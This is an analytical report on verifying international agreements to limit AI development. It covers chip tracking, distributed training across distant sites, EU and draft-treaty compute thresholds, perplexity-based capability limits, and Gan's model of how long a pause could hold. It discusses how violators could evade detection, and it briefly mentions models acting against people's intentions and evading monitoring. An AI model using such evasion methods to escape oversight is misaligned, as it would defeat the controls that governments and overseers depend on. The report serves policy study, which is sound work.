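Very few companies can make the necessary parts. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. There is currently no alternative to this packaging on a similar scale. Only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow each chip through manufacture, testing and packaging until it is installed in a monitored facility. Governments would normally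 refuse transfers to anyone outside the agreement, and would stop production at any factory that inspectors could not track. The 2015 Iran deal applied the same idea to centrifuge parts.

As the compute needed for a violation falls, tracking chips weakens less than searching for data centres, because inspectors follow every chip regardless of the size of the data centre it goes to. But tracking has to become more accurate, because a small error in the count matters more when a violation takes fewer chips. Control of chip factories could also weaken. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for the most advanced chips today, but a secret factory would become more feasible if simpler chips were enough for a violation. They expect such a factory to remain easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so the search for data centres would still fail first.

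The bigger problem is the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI estimates that put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Of these, 15.7 million (78%) can be traced to a particular company. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. That would still be a loose limit on what could be hidden, because a million H100s would nearly match the largest data centre in the world.

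Tracing a chip to its owner also falls well short of locating it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on sales figures, company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and does not cover which country the chips are in. Its Chinese figures exclude smuggled chips. An inspectorate could do better with a legal right to see invoices and serial numbers, which the draft treaty on superintelligence proposes for recent sales.

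Epoch AI has separately located many of the chips by identifying the data centres that hold them. Koopmanschap and Barten give the share as 15%, a figure from November 2025, when Epoch AI covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the share reached an estimated 44% in September 2026. The early figure was evidently low because many of the remaining chips were at sites that Epoch AI had not yet studied.

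However, the 44% is weak evidence about sites whose owners would rather keep them quiet. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers learn of data centres through company announcements, news reports, databases, social media posts and satellite images, then work out the details from images, permits and company documents. Most of these sources depend on someone having mentioned the site publicly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that permits and company publications are not enough by themselves and that images provide an independent check.

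If inspectors began tracking all new chips tomorrow, they would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement started, because no new chips could reach hidden sites afterwards. This first count would be crucial, as it was for centrifuges in Iran. Any chips left out of it would become more useful over time, because better training methods would let the same chips produce more capable models. Delay makes the first count harder because the world's stock of chips keeps growing. The stock was about 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI published its first list of sites, and it has grown by millions since.

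Some other methods do not depend on site size either. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could work even if a developer used fairly small clusters. Each small site employs fewer people who might report it, but training one model across many sites requires more people in total.

Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only specialised AI chips. They leave open whether anyone could use consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors to violate an agreement. If so, inspectors would have to track consumer products, and the concentration of the industry would help them much less.

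### Larger sites at the frontier

The leading developers' sites are meanwhile becoming easier to find. The largest AI data centre in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and the record for a single site has since doubled about every seven months. By late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis had 1.1 million. The largest site by power was Amazon's at New Carlisle, Indiana, where the computers alone drew 1,037 megawatts, about a hundred times the level at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre.

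Chinese sites are smaller but still conspicuous. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is about 78,000 H100-equivalents, nearly eight times Koopmanschap and Barten's figure.

Companies may stop concentrating their chips in this way, because few places can supply several gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* suggests that they could build smaller data centres near power stations in different regions and train one model across all of them. Each site would still use hundreds of megawatts, so satellites could find it easily. But inspectors would have to work out which sites were training the same model before they could tell how large the training run was.

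### Training across distant sites

Verification faces a more serious difficulty if developers can train a powerful model at many small sites connected by the ordinary internet. The main obstacle is communication. In conventional training, the chips process a batch of text, combine what each has learned into one update of the model's parameters, and then start the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over a home connection that uploads 60 million bits a second. Each parameter takes 32 bits, and every update has to travel in both directions:

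2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds

That is about eight days for one update. DeepSeek V3 needed roughly 235,000 updates, so the training would take more than 5,000 years.

Researchers have greatly reduced the communication needed to train a model across several sites. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of quality. Other methods compress the data that the sites send. But the loss of quality grows with the number of sites. Using eight sites instead of one has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and a rough extrapolation suggests 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

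The largest published run of this kind is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. As Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe, anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the training, and a blockchain-based system scored and rewarded each participant's work. Compression cut the size of each exchange more than 146-fold. The model learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run took

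6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did somewhat worse on several tests of common-sense reasoning. The comparison is not controlled, because the two models were trained on different data, but it suggests that training across distant sites can reduce quality only modestly. Llama 2 was released in 2023, so a model of similar ability had been free to download for years before Covenant-72B was trained.

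Covenant-72B was also trained with far less compute than leading models. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch gave for these internet-trained models. The compute used for leading models has recently grown about 5-fold a year, so the gap between Covenant-72B and the newest models is probably wider.

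Training runs over the internet have grown faster than frontier runs, by about 20-fold a year since 2020. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink 4-fold each year and close in a little over five years. Epoch AI doubts that they will continue, because growth depends on people supplying the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a leading model of 2023 or 2024. A network worth as much as Bitcoin's mining equipment could perform about 3 × 10²⁷, enough for a leading model of late 2025. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that the networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold. If they also trained for longer, they could produce models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as in 2025, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

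An agreement that bans a fixed capability could become hard to verify much sooner, because a violator would not need to catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI accepts that such projects limit which models governments can control by watching large data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the detectability of frontier training "could erode within a decade" if distributed training keeps scaling. It also cites a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing and that controlling it would mean controlling the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic.

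The US government has used the technique too. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports that three American nuclear weapons laboratories jointly trained existing Llama models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on scientific papers divided among their supercomputers. They later moved the system to larger classified machines, including El Capitan, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. They wanted to train on data that each laboratory kept on its own site. The project shows that the method works between large institutions with different hardware, but it started from finished models, so it provides little evidence about training a new one at many small sites.

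Training across distant sites threatens the search for large buildings much more than it threatens chip tracking. The organisers of Covenant-72B expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, advanced data-centre chips that would be on the list of inspectors tracking chips from the factory. Mueller's objection would be much stronger if consumer chips could do the same work. Pluralis Research splits models into pieces so that machines with little memory can help train them. It has trained a model over a volunteer network, but that model had only 7.5 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as Covenant-72B.

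## Compute limits in law and in draft treaties

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need a rule about what the owners may do with them. Most laws and proposals use a *compute threshold*, an amount of compute above which a rule applies. Developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, whereas nobody can confidently predict what the finished model will be able to do. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, by about 10-fold a year on Epoch AI's best guess, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models every year.

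### The European threshold

The main threshold in force is in the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total to train it. The Act treats such a model as a systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents, but does not ban the model. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the developer has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, and can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

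Lawmakers expected the EU AI Act's compute threshold to become outdated. Recital 111, an explanatory passage (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for adding tests of what models can do. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art" (text from ai-act-law.eu). That phrase could justify raising the threshold, because the leading developers use more compute every year, or lowering it, because a given amount of compute produces increasingly capable models.

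Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is an example of the second problem. It was trained with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, but it scored nearly as well as GPT-5. The presumption covers GPT-5 if Epoch AI's estimate of its compute is right. The Commission can still classify a model like K2.5 as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, but it then has to assess the model's abilities, which is work that a compute threshold saves.

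American rules set a higher threshold. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A California bill, SB 1047, would initially have applied above the same level, but the governor vetoed it. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP per training run, and many of them far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A 10²⁶ rule that counted each training run separately would have missed most of a leading developer's new models within about three years of the executive order.

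According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, somebody who modifies a model becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model, the law firm Freshfields explains.

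Few modifications come close to the threshold. For s1, it would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a third of what Alibaba used for the base model and nearly 50,000 times what the s1 team used at most. The additional training that turned Kimi K2 into K2.5 would have passed the threshold, since it used about as much compute as the original training, but Moonshot was already responsible for both models. Pinsent Masons reported that when the guidelines were in draft, the AI Office knew of no existing modification large enough to make somebody the provider of a model with systemic risk. The rule spares thousands of small developers from heavy paperwork, but it almost never covers the cheapest way to gain a new ability, which is to improve a model that somebody else has trained.

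### What the Scher draft would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would use compute thresholds to ban training as well as to monitor it. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a central technical body would run it.

| Threshold | Rule above it |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers must report a training run in advance and get approval |
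| 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may do this much further training on an existing model |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may carry out the training run |
| 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility |

To get approval, a developer would have to submit the training code, give officials supervised access to the data, and estimate the total compute. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree in writing before training began. The developer could use only methods from an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

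The limits on chips and on training are designed to work together. At half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore train a small model without approval, but a banned training run would be impractically slow.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because they did not expect models of that size to be dangerous with 2025 methods and wanted some margin for better ones. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that much compute, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Many of those models have public weights, so the draft limits further training but does not try to stop people from using them. The limit on further training would prevent a project like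 K2.5 but not one like s1, which used about a four-thousandth of the permitted compute.

Arms control treaties have used numerical limits before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful now as it was then, but a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2030 will probably be much more capable than one trained with the same amount of compute today.

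### Why the proposed limits differ a thousandfold

Other proposals set very different limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) and the campaign group PauseAI propose a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues (2024) and the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) propose 10²⁷, a thousand times the limit in the Scher draft. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists lower limits, including 10²³ in a treaty by Bilge and 10²¹ in a 2023 paper by Miotti and Wasil.

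The proposed limits differ partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and partly because the proposals give different priority to keeping current AI development legal. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is around the scale of the largest training runs of 2025, so it would have stopped companies from going much further without interfering with their existing work. The Scher draft is meant to halt progress for decades if necessary, and its limit is below the compute of many models already in use. A thousandfold difference between two limits is equivalent to three years of progress if the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, or a little over six years if it falls 3-fold.

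A high limit is much easier to verify, as a rough calculation shows. At the training speed that Parshall assumes for an H100, these are the numbers of chips that would reach each limit in six months:

| Limit | Proposed by | H100s needed for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | Bilge | 8 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues, PauseAI | 800 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre | 80,000 |

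Only the highest limit in the table would take more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents to break, which is roughly the number that satellites can reliably detect. Enforcing the others depends on tracking chips and on cooperation from governments. But McCandlish's disclosure suggests that 10²⁷ FLOP is now too high to restrain the leading developers, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth of that. A limit that satellites can enforce would therefore permit today's most capable models, and probably much better ones later.

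### Lowering the limit

Governments could keep a limit meaningful by lowering it as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a limit that starts at *T*₀ has to fall to

*T*(*t*) = *T*₀ / *g*ᵗ

after *t* years to keep stopping the same models. At *g* = 3, the ban in the Scher draft would fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²², the level at which monitoring now starts, in about four years. At *g* = 10 it would take two.

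The limit on unregistered chips would have to shrink too. At the same rate, it would fall from 16 H100-equivalents to one in two and a half years at *g* = 3, or in about 14 months at *g* = 10. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. A single H100 cost roughly $31,000, which small companies, university groups and some hobbyists can afford. Inspectors would have far more owners to register and buildings to check, and each illegal cluster would be harder to find. If nothing slowed the trend, Scher and colleagues write, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

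The draft allows its compute limits to be changed quickly. The technical body would test legally trained models to measure how much capability a given amount of compute produces. If delay posed a security risk, the body's director-general could immediately lower the training limits or the cluster limit. The change would last 30 days, and the executive council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve keeping it for longer.

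Either country could therefore block a lower limit. The consensus rule is meant to protect the agreement from pressure to relax it, but it also makes it harder to lower a limit that has become too high. This matters more than it would in most treaties, because the agreement weakens every year that the limit stays the same. Each reduction would also impose new costs on companies in both countries, giving them a reason to lobby against it. A lower limit would not affect models already trained legally under the old one.

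Critics also worry that governments would misuse such wide powers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse central control of chips and the monitoring of training runs and researchers, but reply that developing superintelligence without an agreement might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This may persuade someone who expects superintelligence soon. It is less convincing as a reason to keep extending surveillance to smaller users, because the loss of liberty is certain and grows each time the limit is lowered.

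### Restricting research

Governments could instead try to slow the improvements that make a lower limit necessary. Under the Scher draft, they would monitor or prohibit research into better general-purpose training methods, ways to train AI outside monitored facilities, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

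Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think an agreement would fail without such restrictions. Steady progress would at least give governments warning that a compute limit was becoming less effective, while a sudden advance might not. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that an entirely different kind of AI might need so much less compute that limits on chips would hardly matter.

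In principle, limits on compute could slow research without a separate ban, because experiments require chips. To test this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training improvements used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute each one took to develop. About half would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and about half under a limit of eight H100s.

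Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. Some still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s. A limit on cluster size would have stopped that work, even though a limit on total FLOP would have allowed it.

A few improvements matter far more than the rest, so counting them equally is a crude measure of progress. The most valuable one, the Transformer, took little compute to discover. The experiments in the original paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on eight chips that together had roughly a hundredth of the speed of eight H100s. The Scher draft would not have required approval for that amount of training. But Gundlach and Fogelson's team found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Limits on training would therefore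 have greatly reduced its benefits, while doing little to prevent its discovery.

Barnett's method could understate or overstate how much compute research needs. He counted only the experiments that researchers published with each improvement, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later testing on large models. Closed models may also contain improvements that took more compute to find. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully and choose problems that need less of it. The need for compute also seems to be growing. Among improvements that took a significant amount, the total compute used in development rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical one in 2028 would take around 10²⁴ FLOP, and limits near that level might slow research considerably.

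Barnett, one of the Scher draft's four authors, thinks compute limits need legal restrictions alongside them, as the draft proposes, and does not conclude that algorithmic progress is unmanageable. He and his co-authors argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban on funding and publication would stop much of the work without any inspection. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they go to work and put auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors at approved training runs could also look for methods that are not on the list, which would be evidence of secret research.

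The draft acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. American secrecy over centrifuges failed after 1960 partly because foreigners could continue the research abroad. A worldwide ban would avoid that weakness only if nearly every country enforced it.

AI research assistants have since weakened the argument about numbers. In 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could contribute much to creating superintelligence, but they warned that once AI could automate a large part of AI research, controls would have to cover running models as well as training them. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development work. A government that tracks a few hundred key people may therefore miss a growing share of the research. It would have to monitor what models are doing inside data centres, which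 would be much harder than checking for new training runs, according to the draft.

### When verification could be ready

Some verification methods need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that governments could start physical inspections at once if they had access to the data centres. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Baker and colleagues also count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work among the methods that need no new technology, although they are unsure how effective these would be against loyal or well-trained staff.

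Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. They interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible solution to every problem they identified. But they think violators could probably get round all three approaches until researchers make substantial progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic about the time needed, and think a serious effort could make rules at data centres verifiable within a few years.

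The time estimates vary with the level of security assumed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues, which estimated that good built-in mechanisms able to resist a capable government with a lot to lose if caught would take two to five years. Less secure versions might take only months. Scher and colleagues had seen little progress by November 2025, so they counted the two to five years from that date.

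On that schedule, the technology would be ready between late 2027 and late 2030, and new chips with built-in verification would be unlikely to ship before 2028. Most chips in use would still be older ones, and Aarne and colleagues thought replacing them might take four years. Scher and colleagues hope engineers could modify the older chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where those chips were. That would put full coverage between late 2028 and late 2032, assuming somebody funds the work and it goes reasonably well.

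Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres or make sure that chips remained switched off. Baker and colleagues consider violations that use thousands of chips for several months. But if the compute needed for a given ability fell 10-fold each year, it would fall a thousandfold over a three-year wait, and a violation might no longer require a large training run by the time the new technology could monitor one.

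### Limits on what a model can do

Under a fixed compute limit, developers can train more capable models as methods improve. A limit on measured ability avoids this problem because it applies to any model that exceeds it, whether the developer used 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²³, and nobody has to lower it each year.

OpenAI proposed a version of this idea in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, then called in a post for limits that could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the common metric.

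To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage of *n* tokens that it has not seen before. At each step, the model assigns a probability *q* to the token that actually comes next. The average error, called the loss, is

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *q*

and perplexity is e^*L*. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, so a limit would be a score that no model may go below. The measure has stayed informative while many ordinary tests have become too easy.

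The post left out most of what an enforceable agreement would need. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published his own company's figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It describes a model after pre-training and takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, Kaplan compared several OpenAI models on a combined scale of ability:

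| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. He expects a limit on pre-training to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents. Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use a pause in pre-training to find better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

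These are strong objections to perplexity, but not to ability limits in general. Kaplan himself wants companies to track the finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent, but they are harder to measure, and governments would have to agree on the tests.

Enforcing a limit on a model's abilities requires access to the model. Kaplan's figures included three models that Anthropic had not released. According to 机器之心, the one from November scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Outsiders learned of it only because Anthropic chose to publish the results. Inspectors would need to test models before release, and preferably during training, because a forbidden model already exists by the end of training.

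Rival governments would find it difficult to arrange access to each other's models for testing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that the tester has to know that the model is the real one, and the owner has to know that the tester cannot steal it. Secure hardware can help by running only software that both sides have approved, but current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Test results can also go out of date, because somebody may find a new way of prompting an old model that makes it far more capable. A model that passed its test could therefore exceed the limit later without any further training.

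An agreement that limited models' abilities would still have to track chips to find secret projects, because inspectors cannot test a model they do not know exists.

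## Estimates of how long a verified AI agreement could hold

Two trends limit how long an agreement to restrain AI can last. The compute needed for a forbidden ability keeps falling, so a violator eventually needs too few chips for anyone to notice. The world's stock of chips also keeps growing, so a country that decides to cheat can progress faster. Published estimates of how long an agreement could hold range from under two years to several decades, largely because they are based on different assumptions about these trends.

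### A simple calculation

The numbers here are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that a violation now needs 100,000 H100-equivalents and that the detection floor is 10,000, roughly what satellites can find if nobody hides the site. The gap closes once the compute needed has fallen tenfold. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, that takes

*t* = ln(100,000 ÷ 10,000) ÷ ln *g*

years. These are the results in months for several of the disputed rates, with two other detection floors for comparison:

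| Annual fall in compute needed | Floor of 10,000 H100-equivalents | Floor of 10 megawatts, with chips improving | Floor of 1,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 | 24 | 80 |
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 27 | 18 | 53 |
| 10-fold | 12 | 10 | 24 |
| 60-fold | Under 7 | 6 | 13 |

The estimate depends most on how quickly the number of chips needed for a dangerous violation falls, which is very uncertain. It also depends on the starting number, which nobody knows. At a tenfold decline each year, starting from a million chips would let an agreement hold for two years instead of one.

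Better chips shorten the window, because the floor depends on power and the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. A ban on making new chips would remove most of this effect. Tracking existing chips lengthens the window. If inspectors' records were good enough to reveal 1,000 missing chips, the compute needed would have to fall a hundredfold before the window closed, which would take twice as long.

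Halting frontier development would probably also lengthen the time an agreement could hold, because followers would have less to learn from the leaders. All the measured rates of progress come from years when the leaders were advancing quickly, and nobody knows how much slower progress would be during a halt.

A violator willing to train for longer could shorten the window further. Doubling the training time halves the number of chips needed, so the window would close one halving time earlier. That is eight months at the slower of the two middle rates and less than four months at the rate of tenfold a year.

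### Gan's model of a pause

The most detailed estimate concerns the growing stock of chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Texas A&M University economist Li Gan models a pause between two rival countries, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind.

The follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at a speed *a*. It also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the follower catches up after

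*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to learn, so it has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. In Gan's main example, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, and the follower takes 12 months to close the six-month gap. The six and 12 months are forecasters' judgments and not measurements.

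During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. Either could secretly resume. The *response window* is the time the other country has to discover this and restart its own programme before it loses its position. Both countries keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that begins later can work faster. The time the follower would need to catch up with the leader falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. The follower's models get no closer to the leader's during the pause, so comparing the two countries' models would not reveal that this time had shortened.

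Gan then asks whether both countries would want to keep the agreement. In the example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it alone advances and the other never responds, 1.0 if they race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, so the chance that they do so within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). After a discovery, the other country restarts, because racing (1.0) is better for it than waiting (0.6). Cheating therefore does not pay if

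*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ *w* = 0.383 ÷ *w*

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so

*m* ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that length at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the monitoring would cost the two countries more than the agreement is worth to them.

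Gan varies the example in several ways:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Cannot start |
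| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Shared safety research helps because it makes cooperation less dangerous and so more valuable. Both countries will then pay for more monitoring and be less tempted to cheat. The 31.8-month figure is close to the end of the planned 36-month pause, when a cheating country would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

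Cooperation is harder between similar rivals because a follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it approaches the leader. This is a problem for a US-China agreement if the gap between the two countries is small. In December 2026, China's best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models, half the lag Gan assumes.

### What the 18.9 months leave out

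An agreement can "hold" in Gan's sense while offering little protection against a government that decides to cheat. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters a rational government has a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time. A government that miscalculated, or valued a lead more than Gan assumes, would therefore have a 68% chance of success. To cut that to 10%, inspectors would need a discovery rate of about 0.19 a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for. The economic test is therefore too weak if a single violation could be catastrophic.

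Gan acknowledges that the payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative. The model fixes the follower's research programme in advance, and it derives the follower's window but assumes the leader's. It also assumes that inspectors' findings are always true and public, that the countries never renegotiate or renew the agreement, and that compute grows at the same rate whatever happens, although a pause might change how much companies invest. The simulated risks also depend on simple assumptions about safety research and about whether the danger ends when the first country finishes developing advanced AI.

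Gan thinks these omissions could change the answer in either direction. Regular renewals and better verification technology could make cooperation easier, while false alarms and private information could make it harder. According to the paper, its dates follow from the chosen inputs and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last.

Elsewhere in the paper, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader's paused models. But the leader then restarts and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. The game therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because it could give a country a military advantage.

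The payoffs also assume a less dangerous race than Gan's simulation. In the simulation, a race at full speed has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart in response is not credible and monitoring cannot deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation can then hold only until month 10.4.

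### When both trends operate

In Gan's model of a pause, the number of chips grows but nobody's methods improve, whereas in the simple calculation, better methods reduce the number of chips a violator needs. If countries stopped making chips, that would remove Gan's reason for the follower's catch-up time to shrink, but better methods could still make a violation easier to hide.

The two trends would reinforce each other, because better methods let a secret programme do more with each chip. One of Gan's variations gives a rough idea of the effect. In it, compute doubles every three months, which is 16-fold growth a year, compared with 4-fold in the main example. Adding a 4-fold yearly improvement in methods to the main example during the pause would have the same effect, if better methods helped exactly as much as extra chips. The last month of cooperation would then fall from month 18.9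 to about month 10.9. If methods improved tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, it would come even earlier.

Smaller sites would also make each discovery more expensive, but Gan holds that cost constant. If it rose by only 25%, the window that cooperation requires would lengthen from 6.89 months to about 8.6 months, which is the follower's catch-up time after one year. Cooperation would then end at month 12 even if nothing else changed.

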